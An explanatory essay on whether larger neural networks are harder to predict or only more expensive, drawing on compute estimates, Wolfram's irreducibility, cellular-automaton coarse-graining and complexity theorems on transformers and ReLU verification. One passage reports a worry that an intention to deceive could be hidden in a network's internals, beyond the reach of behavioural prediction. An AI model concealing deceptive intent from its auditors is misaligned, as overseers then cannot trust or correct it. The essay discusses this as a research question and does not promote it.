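# Is a larger neural network harder to predict, or only more expensive?

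## What it means to predict a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them a little at a time until the program's outputs on example data are close to the ones its makers want. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT series are neural networks that take in a piece of text and predict what comes next. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of the 2019 model, has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. GPT-4, from 2023, is probably about ten times larger than GPT-3.

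Nobody disputes that a larger neural network takes more arithmetic to run. People disagree about whether its behaviour is also harder to predict in any further sense. On one view, prediction only takes more computation, in proportion to the computation needed to run the network. The opposing view has two versions. One holds that no method can reveal a trained network's behaviour with less computation than running it. The other holds that such methods exist for small networks but stop working on large ones. Comparing these views requires a unit of computation and a clear idea of what someone is trying to predict.

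### What one run costs

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The number of neurons in a layer is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. A forward pass is one run of the network on one input.

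A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. At the start of a forward pass, the program replaces each token with a list of numbers (1,600 in GPT-2 XL). Each layer transforms that list first in an attention stage, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then in a feed-forward stage, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the program turns the result into 50,257 probabilities, one for each token that might come next.

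Almost all the arithmetic in a forward pass is multiplication by weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the usual estimate for a forward pass is about two operations per parameter per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts the parameters and operations for each stage. With the standard proportions, a layer of width d has 4d² weights in its attention stage and 8d² in its feed-forward stage, so the whole network has about 12 × depth × width² parameters. For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of width 1,600, this formula gives 1.47 billion parameters. Most of the remaining parameters are in the vocabulary table.

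By this rule, GPT-2 XL needs about 3 billion operations per token and GPT-3 needs about 350 billion, about 117 times as many.

The rule of two operations per parameter is close enough for short inputs, but it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones and the final conversion into probabilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula that includes both. These terms make up a larger share of the computation in small networks, so with 1,024 tokens of text in each model, including them lowers the ratio between GPT-3 and GPT-2 XL from 117 to about 108. The rule is also less accurate for very long inputs, because the comparison work grows with the length of the text. At GPT-3's width, that work would equal the work done by the weights at around 150,000 tokens, which is far more than GPT-3 can accept but within the limits of some recent models.

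OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety, and has not disclosed it since. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts it at 1.8 trillion parameters, which is best read as an outside estimate. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reports a rumoured figure of 1.76 trillion.

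If the leaks are right, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only a fraction of those parameters on any one token. In such a model, the feed-forward stage has several parallel versions (the experts), and a small selector sends each token to a few of them. The two-operations rule applies only to the parameters used, called the active parameters. The research group Epoch AI assumes 16 experts, two of them active per token, and about 55 billion attention parameters that every token uses. Those 55 billion plus an eighth of the remaining parameters make roughly 275 billion active parameters, or 550 billion operations per token. If these guesses are right, GPT-4 has 1,200 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and takes about 180 times as much arithmetic to run.

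The money and time needed to run a model depend only loosely on how much arithmetic it does. All 1.8 trillion of GPT-4's parameters have to be in memory, whether or not a given token uses them, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 behaves like an ordinary model with about 950 billion parameters when it has to produce text quickly. According to a leak reported by The Decoder, GPT-4 cost three times as much to run as the 175-billion-parameter model, although the number of active parameters alone would suggest about 1.6 times. Arithmetic is still the better unit for comparing methods of prediction, since it does not change with the hardware. Newer models are also not always larger. Erdil inferred from prices and serving speeds that GPT-4o, the 2024 successor to GPT-4, had only about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two.

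### Four prediction targets

"Predicting GPT-4" could mean several tasks that require vastly different amounts of computation. The obvious way to do any of them is to run the network and observe what it does, so the computation this takes is the baseline for judging cleverer methods.

Predicting **one output** means working out what the network will produce on a particular input, which takes one forward pass. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is about 3 trillion operations with GPT-2 XL and 350 trillion with GPT-3. The pass yields probabilities for the next token. To write a text, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 passes. Passes after the first take much less computation because the software keeps its earlier results and processes only the newest token. Predicting the exact wording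 also requires the random numbers used to pick the tokens.

Predicting a network can mean estimating an average over inputs, such as how often it refuses requests in a large collection. The standard method is to sample inputs at random, run the network on them, and average the results. For a yes-or-no question, the typical error after n runs is at most 1/(2√n), so reducing it to ε takes up to 1/(4ε²) runs. An error of one percentage point takes up to 2,500 runs, and a tenth of a point takes up to 250,000. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network, just as an opinion poll of 2,500 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. As with a poll, the result holds only for the population sampled.

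**The probability of a rare output.** The number of passes needed to see a rare output, or to measure its probability, grows as 1/p, where p is that probability. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, it takes a million passes on average to see one. After a million passes there is still a 37% chance of having seen none, and it takes about three million to bring that chance down to 5%. Measuring the probability to within a tenth of its value takes about a hundred million.

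OpenAI ran into this problem when it forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The forecast used the logarithm of the fraction of attempts that succeed, which is undefined when a small model never succeeds. The company called very low success rates "difficult or impossible to estimate" and restricted the method to exercises that every model had solved at least once in many attempts.

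Predicting a neural network can mean predicting whether any input gives a certain output, for example whether any prompt, however odd, makes a language model print a given password. One pass on the right prompt proves that such a prompt exists, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every prompt. There are about 127 trillion possible prompts of just three tokens. A processor doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 36 years to run them all through GPT-2 XL, and over 4,000 years for GPT-3, if it started each prompt afresh. At GPT-2's full length of 1,024 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible prompts, more than any computer will ever be able to try. Whether a cleverer search could avoid trying every prompt is a question for complexity theory.

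In operations, for inputs of 1,000 tokens, the baselines compare as follows.

| Prediction target | Forward passes | GPT-2 XL | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 1 | 3 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| An average, to within one percentage point | 2,500 | 7.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| A one-in-a-million output, seen once on average | 1,000,000 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Whether any input gives a certain output | about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ | about 10⁴⁷¹⁴ | about 10⁴⁷¹⁶ |

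Moving from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3 multiplies the compute in every row of the table by 117. Moving down the table increases it far more. Answering a question about GPT-2 XL's one-in-a-million behaviour takes thousands of times more compute than answering one about a single output of GPT-3.

### Two tests of "only more expensive"

The baseline way to predict a network is to run it. A shortcut is a method that answers a question about the network with less computation than running it would take. It might work from the weights, use a smaller model that imitates the network, or exploit some regularity in the network's behaviour. The two sides disagree about whether shortcuts exist and what happens to them as networks grow, and two tests show how their views differ.

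The growth test is whether the total compute needed for prediction grows faster than the compute needed to run the network. If running the network and answering a given question by the most efficient method both take 117 times as much compute, the answer is no. The saving test is whether the saving from the best shortcut shrinks as the network grows. The saving is the compute needed to answer by running the network divided by the compute needed to answer by the shortcut. A larger network is "only more expensive" to predict if the answer to both tests is no.

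An invented example shows how the tests work. Suppose sampling takes 2,500 passes to estimate some average, and a shortcut reaches the same accuracy on GPT-2 XL with the compute of 25 passes, a 100-fold saving. If the shortcut still takes the compute of 25 passes on GPT-3, where each pass uses 117 times as much compute, then prediction has only become more expensive. But if the shortcut's compute grows with the square of the parameter count, it needs as much as 2,900 passes on GPT-3, which is worse than sampling. Sampling then becomes the most efficient method again, and the compute needed for the estimate has risen 11,700-fold while the compute needed to run the model has risen 117-fold, so the answer to both tests is yes.

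Sampling can still estimate an average on the larger network in 2,500 passes, so the number of passes needed can rise to 2,500 at most. A yes on the growth test for this target would therefore mean that a shortcut that worked on small networks no longer works on larger ones, not that the number of passes grows without limit.

The tests can mislead if they leave out the compute used in preparation. A table of the model's responses to every three-token prompt would answer questions with almost no further compute, but filling it in would take 127 trillion passes. The tests can also mislead if they compare methods at different accuracies. Plain sampling needs a hundred times less compute when the estimate can be ten times less precise, so a shortcut that makes the same trade is no more efficient than sampling.

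The answer also depends on what is held fixed as the network grows. If developers train a large model so well that it gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, where a smaller one did so once in a thousand, measuring the rate takes a thousand times as many passes. But a small model with the same rate would need just as many, because the increase comes from the rarity of the behaviour. Input length can have a similar effect. GPT-3 accepts 2,048 tokens where GPT-2 accepts 1,024, which raises the number of possible full-length inputs from about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ to about 10⁹⁶²⁸. An exhaustive search therefore fails the growth test between these two models because of the longer inputs, not the extra parameters.

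### The cost argument

The case that a larger network is only more expensive to predict is simplest for a single output. A trained network is a fixed list of multiplications and additions. Anyone who has the weights and the input can carry them out and get the output itself, with no modelling error. An exact copy of the network is therefore always an adequate predictor of a single output, and it needs at most one pass. This holds for both GPT-2 and GPT-4, so on this argument they differ only in how much arithmetic a prediction takes. By outside estimates of GPT-4's size, predicting one of its outputs takes about 180 times as much arithmetic as predicting one of GPT-2 XL's.

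Anyone who has a network's weights has an exact copy of the network and can run it on any input, as often as their budget allows. Forecasters rarely have this advantage. A meteorologist, for example, can measure the atmosphere only at scattered points and has no copy of it to run ahead of time.

The same argument applies to predicting averages and rare outputs. The number of passes needed depends on the accuracy wanted and on the probability of the event, but not on the number of parameters. A larger network only increases the compute needed for each pass.

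It is a strong argument, and for single outputs I see no way round its central claim.

Running a copy of a network sets an upper limit on the computation needed to predict it, but doesn't show how much less another method might need. Someone who believes that networks are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find the result with much less work than the network itself does, can accept every step of the argument that a copy is a predictor. They would consider the copy the best predictor there is, and see the lack of a better one as the problem.

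The copy also needs the same input as the original, which is easy to arrange for a question typed into a chat window. But when a model works as an agent, browsing websites or editing files over many steps, each input depends on the effects of its earlier outputs. A forecaster would then have to duplicate the websites and files as well as the network, and the work this takes has little to do with the number of parameters.

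The argument is weakest when the question is whether any prompt produces a given output. Running a copy tests one prompt per pass, and GPT-2 XL has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible prompts, so the compute needed for each pass hardly matters. Showing that no prompt produces the output would require a method that avoids testing every prompt, for GPT-2 XL as much as for GPT-4.

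## The argument that networks are computationally irreducible

Computational irreducibility is an idea from Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica. He has argued since the 1980s that many processes can't be predicted with much less computation than it takes to run them. In 2024 he applied the idea to neural networks, and other writers have drawn conclusions from it about regulation and AI safety research.

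### Rule 30 and a planet's orbit

Wolfram's standard example is a cellular automaton, in which a fixed rule repeatedly generates a new row of black and white cells from the row above. In the simplest kind, called elementary, the colour of a new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. These three cells can have eight colour combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules.

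Under rule 30, a new cell is black if exactly one of two things is true: the cell above and to the left is black, or at least one of the other two is. Starting from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows are:

```
row 0    . . . . 1 . . . .
row 1    . . . 1 1 1 . . .
row 2    . . 1 1 0 0 1 . .
row 3    . 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 .
row 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell of row 2, for instance, has three black cells above it, so both conditions hold and it is white. From the top, the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and then looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reported that the first billion cells of the column never settle into a repeating pattern and that 500,025,038 of them are black. Finding the nth cell by applying the rule takes on the order of n² cell updates, or about a trillion for the millionth cell.

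By contrast, we can directly calculate the position of a single planet orbiting a star at any given time. Dividing the elapsed time by the length of the planet's year gives the number of orbits. Only the fractional part matters, because whole orbits bring the planet back to where it started. Multiplying that fraction by 2π gives an angle M. The equation M = E − e sin E, where e measures how stretched the orbit is, then gives a second angle E, which fixes the position. A few rounds of approximation solve the equation, and they take no longer for a date a million years away than for next week. Simulating the orbit hour by hour for a million years would take almost nine billion steps.

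Nobody has proved that rule 30 lacks a formula of this sort. Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column, including whether finding the nth cell takes at least about n steps of work. *Rule 30*, on the mathematics website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, listed all three as open in October 2026. Even a proof that it does take that many steps would leave room for a much faster method. The direct method takes about a trillion updates to reach the millionth cell, and the proof would rule out only methods that need far fewer than a million.

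Some parts of the pattern are predictable. The diagonals parallel to its right edge all repeat, with periods that are powers of two. The 54th repeats every 4,194,304 rows, so you can find its colour in row one trillion by dividing by the period and checking an earlier row. This method doesn't work for the centre column because the centre cell of row t lies on the t-th diagonal, and the periods soon become enormous as t increases.

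Wolfram calls such exceptions pockets of reducibility. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), he says that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them and that science consists largely of finding them. He expects irreducibility to be common because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations, so a predictor has no advantage over the system it predicts. The principle is a hypothesis. Mathematicians have proved that some computations have no shortcut, but those proofs come from complexity theory and do not depend on the principle.

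Wolfram also tried to train a neural network to predict the later steps of a cellular automaton without computing each one in between. The automaton's patterns mix simple and complicated regions. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and it learned from 32 million examples. It was given the top half of a pattern 64 cells wide and had to fill in the bottom half. It got the simple regions right and the complicated ones only roughly, and small errors grew from row to row. This is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, because it shows only that one network failed to find one.

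### Wolfram's small trained networks

For his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram wanted trained systems small enough to draw. He first trained an ordinary network of about 100 parameters to reproduce a function of one number that jumps between fixed values. He then removed connections so that each neuron took input from at most two others, and the network could still learn the function.

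Wolfram's simplest systems were grids in which every cell applies one of two simple rules, such as cellular automaton rules 4 and 146. To train a grid, his program switched the rule in one randomly chosen cell, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated. The program found grids that kept a pattern alive for exactly 50 steps. After 50,000 such changes, it also found one that approximated the original function.

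Wolfram could see every cell of these grids and still found no mechanism in most of them. Different random changes led to quite different solutions. A person can design a simple grid for the 50-step task, with a single well-placed cell using the second rule, but the training procedure normally arrived at a complicated one that also lasted 50 steps. He concludes that training picks out, from a vast stock of complicated computations, one that "happens to work", rather than building a mechanism. He compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, whose pattern can be explained only by which stones there were. On this view, researchers can trace each step of a trained network but should not expect a general account of why the steps lead to the right answer.

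The experiments show that small trained systems look complicated, but Wolfram did not compare the work of predicting one with the work of running it. His first example suggests that a network's behaviour can be easy to predict even when nobody has explained how it works inside. He trained the 100-parameter network to copy a function that can be written on one line. For an input in the training range, you can predict the network's output by checking which interval the input falls in, which takes a few comparisons instead of about a hundred multiplications. The prediction may be slightly off near the function's jumps.

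Wolfram argues that people who want to know in advance what a system will do have to build it to be reducible, and so give up the full power of computation. The policy writer Dean Ball took up this argument in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, written after a US Senate roadmap had suggested that lawmakers consider explainability requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Ball groups neural networks with markets and biological evolution as "emergent orders", which arise without anyone designing them and resist rational explanation. If Wolfram is right, Ball writes, a network's power trades off against how well people can interpret it. Ball still expects engineers to make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", though never perfectly so, which leaves room for many shortcuts.

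One of Wolfram's own examples complicates the trade-off. He built a grid by hand to compute the function behind another automaton, rule 110, and a reader with the diagram can follow how it works. Training found smaller grids for functions of this kind, but they were unreadable. A readable grid can therefore compute the same function as an unreadable one, though here it needs more cells. Whether this is also true of language models is unknown, because nobody has written a readable program that does what GPT-2 does.

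### The argument from biology

Since 2022, AI safety researchers have debated a version of the argument that likens neural networks to living systems. It starts from a claim by the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues that nobody can forecast an ecosystem in detail without letting it run. They give three reasons: it is hard to list in advance which features of the environment will matter, the species interact in too many ways, and organisms create new niches as they go.

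Supporters then extend the argument to genes and brains, which also interact with complicated surroundings. They put large neural networks in the same class because a simple training procedure, like natural selection, produces intricate structure that nobody designed, and because an AI agent acts in surroundings that react to it. They conclude that the most efficient way to predict such an agent is to run it in the exact environment where it will work, and that studying its weights cannot replace this. They accept that simple models can reliably predict some things, but only a few. For example, evolutionary theory correctly predicts that most sexually reproducing species have about as many sons as daughters, but biologists have few other predictions that precise.

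One weakness of the analogy is that ecosystems themselves may not be irreducible. Ecologists lack most of the data they would need to simulate an ecosystem, so their poor record of predicting one could be due to knowing too little about its current state.

The Human Brain Project, which supporters of the argument cite as a cautionary tale, has the same problem. This European programme began in 2013 with a planned budget of about $1.6 billion and aimed to simulate a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections. Hundreds of neuroscientists had protested against it within a year, and it ended in 2023 without such a simulation. Supporters blame computational irreducibility for this.

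But irreducibility only rules out shortcuts. If brains are irreducible, simulating one step by step is the best way to predict it, so irreducibility can't explain why the project failed. It more likely failed because nobody had a list of a human brain's connections and their strengths to copy. At the time, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan called the plan for a larger simulation "radically premature", and critics have also blamed bad management.

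Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network, record every intermediate value, and run the network again with a single number changed. Supporters of the irreducibility argument accept that this access helps with prediction, but they expect it to help only moderately because it doesn't tell researchers what surroundings the network will meet. That is a fair point about an agent acting on the web, but it has little force when the question is how a model responds to a fixed set of prompts.

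### Cheap facts about expensive systems

Critics of the argument mainly object that broad predictions can be easy even when detailed ones are not. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Predicting its next move takes about as much computation as AlphaZero uses to choose it, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human opponent. A researcher who discovered from a program's weights that it searches ahead and rates winning positions highly could make the same prediction without watching a game. Another critic points out that people are predictable in a similar way, since knowing someone's goals and habits tells you a lot about what they will do, even without a map of their neurons.

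Supporters accept both examples but answer that the facts most important for safety may not be coarse. They suspect that an intention to deceive is spread through a network's internals as an animal's sex drive is spread through its genes. Biologists learned about that drive by watching animals, not by reading genomes. Supporters add that a model of a network's behaviour in familiar conditions is not guaranteed to hold in unfamiliar ones. One critic replied that a guarantee is too much to ask, because every science except fundamental physics works with approximations. These carry over to new conditions well in chemistry and badly in ecology. Nobody yet knows whether neural networks will be more like chemistry or ecology in this respect.

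The same critic objected that the term "irreducible" reduces a matter of degree to a yes-or-no question. Suppose the best method of estimating how often a model refuses requests needs a tenth of the computation that sampling does. Someone who defines a shortcut as a millionfold saving would call the model irreducible, even though the method would save an auditor 90% of the computation.

Cellular automata can be used to test how common coarse-grained shortcuts are. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tried to find one for each of the 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and summarised each block with a single symbol, which throws away detail. They then looked for a second rule that works on the summaries alone. This rule counts as a coarse-graining if applying it once always gives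 the same result as running the original automaton for N steps and then summarising the blocks.

Rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns, shows how this can work. Suppose the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only if all three of its cells are black. Checking the possible cases shows that under rule 146, three neighbouring black cells can appear only beneath five neighbouring black cells. Those five require seven in the row before, and those seven require nine. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on both sides were black at the start, which is rule 128, one of the simplest automata. Under rule 128, a run of L black blocks loses one block at each end at every step, so L − 2t remain after t steps, and the forecaster can calculate this without simulating the steps in between.

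Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. They concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of how complex a physical system is, because an irreducible system can still have predictable large-scale behaviour.

The count of 240 makes prediction sound easier than it is, because a shortcut is useful only if it answers a question that someone has. For rule 110, the simplest coarse-graining amounts to the fact that the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row. This fact takes no computation to use, but it gives a forecaster almost no information about the computation under way. Even the result for rule 146 is limited. Long black runs are rare in a random starting row and soon shrink away, after which the forecast is just that no block is entirely black.

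Rule 30 was among the 16 rules for which no coarse-graining had been found. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search with a faster method. They covered every possible summary for blocks of up to seven cells, considering only cases where the simpler automaton is also elementary. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for those 16 rules. Nobody knows whether larger blocks would work.

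There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to summarise a seven-cell block as black or white, far too many to try them all. The faster search method avoids most of them, but it still needed roughly ten times as many comparisons for each cell added to the block. A quick way to predict a system can therefore take a lot of computation to find, and a fair comparison with simply running the system has to include that computation.

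### Whether the argument depends on size

Wolfram argues for irreducibility in trained networks with as few as about 100 parameters, and he draws the same conclusion from even smaller grids. Ball doubts that people will ever fully explain any neural network, even one much simpler than today's leading models. Neither gives a reason to think GPT-4 is more irreducible than GPT-2.

The difficulty of predicting a cellular automaton comes from the number of steps. Rule 30 is a table of eight entries, however many steps it runs. A forward pass has a fixed number of steps, 48 layers in GPT-2 XL and 96 in GPT-3, so much less irreducibility can build up in it than in a million rows of an automaton. Generating a long text is more like a long automaton run, because each new token depends on the earlier ones, but 10,000 tokens take 10,000 passes with either model.

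Wolfram expects some regularities to become plainer as systems grow. No one can follow the motion of every molecule in a gas, but a gas with enough molecules has a steady pressure. A large network's average error likewise follows a smooth curve during training. He doubts that these regularities reveal much about what a network is computing.

In the biological version, size does matter, because unpredictability comes from the number of interacting parts. But Beckage and colleagues conjecture that predictions stop getting worse once complexity passes a threshold, which may be quite low. If networks behave the same way, even GPT-2 XL could already be far past it.

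Size might also matter indirectly, because people give more capable models longer tasks, and a forecaster then has to reproduce more of the environment the model interacts with. But a small model that could sustain a task of the same length would require the same extra work.

If the strongest form of the argument is correct, though, no method can predict GPT-2 XL or GPT-4 with less computation than running the model takes, so neither has a shortcut. The larger network then takes more computation to predict only because it takes more to run. It would be harder to predict in a further sense only if small networks had shortcuts that large ones lack, and none of these writers measured how the computation needed to predict a network changes with its size.

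## What worst-case complexity theorems say

Complexity theory studies how much computation problems take. Most of its theorems concern the worst case, so a method counts as fast only if it is fast on every network and input of a given size, including networks that nobody would ever train. The theorems also concern how the number of steps grows with the input's length, n. A method is polynomial-time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n², and P is the set of yes-or-no problems that have such methods.

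### One output

The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some computations have no large shortcut. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version in 1965. Its modern form implies that some problem can be solved in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but that no program can solve it in n² steps.

The proof constructs such a problem. Let D be a program whose input is the text of another program. D runs that program on its own text for a limited number of steps, somewhat more than n², and then outputs the opposite answer. With the overhead of the simulation, D takes about n³ steps. Now suppose that a program Q gives the same answers as D in only n² steps. When D receives the text of Q, it has time to run Q to the end and output the opposite of Q's answer. So Q and D disagree on that input, and Q cannot exist. (If Q's text is so short that the overhead uses up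 D's limit, adding comments makes it long enough.)

D has no use outside this proof, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a network trained to continue text resembles D. The theorem also guarantees only that any faster program makes some mistakes, and a predictor of GPT-4 that was wrong on one prompt in a million would still be very useful.

Counting operations gives a firmer limit for a predictor that works from the weights. If every weight might affect the output, the predictor has to read them all, which takes at least one operation per weight. A forward pass takes two operations per weight for each token. A predictor that rereads the weights for each prompt can therefore reduce the number of operations by at most a factor of 2 on a one-token prompt, or 2,000 on a 1,000-token prompt. These limits are the same for GPT-2 XL and GPT-3, but a predictor can avoid them by reading the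 weights once and reusing the results for many prompts.

Running many tokens together also allows a shortcut. Passing n tokens through a layer with n inputs and n outputs means multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, which takes n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. OpenAI showed in October 2026 that about n^2.25 are enough. A month later it proved that any method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least half of n^2.25 multiplications and divisions, as Bill Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). When n grows tenfold, the schoolbook method takes 1,000 times as many multiplications and the new one about 178 times as many, so the proven saving grows with the network. In practice, algorithms of this type are usually faster only for tables far larger than any in use. The lower bound covers only tables with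 no special structure, and trained weights may have such structure.

### Sequential steps

Transformers, the family of networks that includes the GPT models, process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, one layer after another. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows how this limits what one forward pass can compute. It compares the pass to a circuit of threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least a certain number of its input bits are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates and a depth that doesn't depend on the input's length. Adding, multiplying and dividing numbers are all in TC⁰. A transformer layer consists of operations like these, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers is also in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each stored value grows only with the logarithm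 of the prompt's length.

Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P. If they are right, then for long enough prompts, a transformer that answers immediately after reading its prompt cannot solve every system of linear equations or draw every conclusion that follows from a list of if-then rules. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that this result does not rule out success on short prompts.

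Adding neurons to each layer does not lift this limit. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the prompt. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion when the precision of the numbers grows too, because extra width and precision only add room for intermediate values. But if depth grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, a transformer can determine whether a path connects two points in a graph, which is probably impossible at fixed depth.

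The TC⁰ result means that a forecaster never needs a long chain of dependent steps to predict one next token. With enough parallel processors, the prediction takes little time. It may still take as much total arithmetic as the forward pass, since a shallow circuit can have very many gates.

Written reasoning changes what a transformer can compute, because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a suitably built transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing roughly t tokens. The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many tokens it may write before answering a prompt of length n.

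| Tokens of reasoning | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Problems within TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems within TC⁰ |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |

Letting a model write about log n tokens of reasoning, where n is the prompt's length in tokens, adds no computational power in theory, because a circuit can check every possible piece of reasoning at once. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, log₂ n is 10, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The number of possible texts grows polynomially with n, but nobody could build a circuit large enough to check them all.

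Together with the time hierarchy theorem, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows that some transformers are close to computationally irreducible. For a problem that takes about t steps and has no large shortcut, the weights can be set by hand so that the transformer solves it in t tokens of reasoning. Running the transformer takes on the order of t² operations, because it compares each new token with the earlier ones. A forecaster can cut that to about t by running the Turing machine that the transformer simulates, but no method is faster than that by a large factor. The number of weights stays the same as t grows, so the irreducibility comes from the length of the reasoning, just as it comes from the number of rows in rule 30.

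If a reasoning model correctly solves one of the hardest problems in P, and TC⁰ is smaller than P, then no fixed-depth transformer of polynomial width can predict the model's final answer on every long prompt without taking sequential steps of its own before answering.

### Whether any input gives a certain output

Complexity theory's strongest results are about whether any input makes a network produce a certain output. These results use 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a formula's variables makes every clause in the formula true. Each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or".

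A small neural network can check such a choice. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that the negation of a is 1 − a. ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. If s is the number of true literals in a clause, then

1 − ReLU(1 − s)

is 0 when s is 0, and 1 when s is 1, 2 or 3. This gives the truth value of the clause. With m clauses, the network adds up these values and computes

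ReLU(sum − (m − 1)),

which is 1 if all m clauses are true and 0 otherwise.

One example is the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (a or b or not c). With a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the second clause has no true literal, so its value is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. The other two clauses each have value 1, so the sum is 2 and the output is ReLU(2 − 2) = 0. The table gives this input and three others.

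| a, b, c | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The other four inputs all give 1. A formula with all eight possible clauses on three variables would exclude all eight inputs, so its network would never output 1.

This construction quickly turns any 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network of m + 1 neurons. The network outputs 1 on some input exactly when the formula has a solution. So a polynomial-time method for deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network output 1 would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Because 3-SAT is NP-hard, this would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no such method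 exists.

The encoding fails if inputs can be fractions. Setting a, b and c to ½ gives every clause s = 1.5, so the network outputs 1 even for the formula with no solution. To prevent this, the network can subtract a penalty of ½ − ReLU(½ − x) − ReLU(x − ½) for each input x before the final ReLU. For inputs between 0 and 1, the penalty is zero only at 0 and 1. The penalty is unnecessary for language models because tokens are discrete.

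Katz, Barrett and colleagues gave a hardness proof of this sort in *Reluplex* (2017). *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer. It also confirmed that the problem is in NP. A list of which neurons are active serves as an easily checked solution because it reduces the network to linear equations and inequalities, whereas an input with endless decimals would not. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) strengthened the hardness result to networks with one hidden layer and one output, which are about the simplest networks with a hidden layer.

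Katz and colleagues also showed that an NP-hard problem can be manageable in practice. Their program, Reluplex, checked safety properties of networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons that could be on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. Reluplex avoided checking most of them by splitting the problem into cases only when necessary.

NP-hardness alone does not show that a larger network is harder to check than a smaller one with the same possible inputs, because in the encoding the number of variables grows along with the number of clauses. With 30 variables, exhaustive search takes about 1.07 billion passes regardless of the number of clauses, so extra clauses only add computation to each pass.

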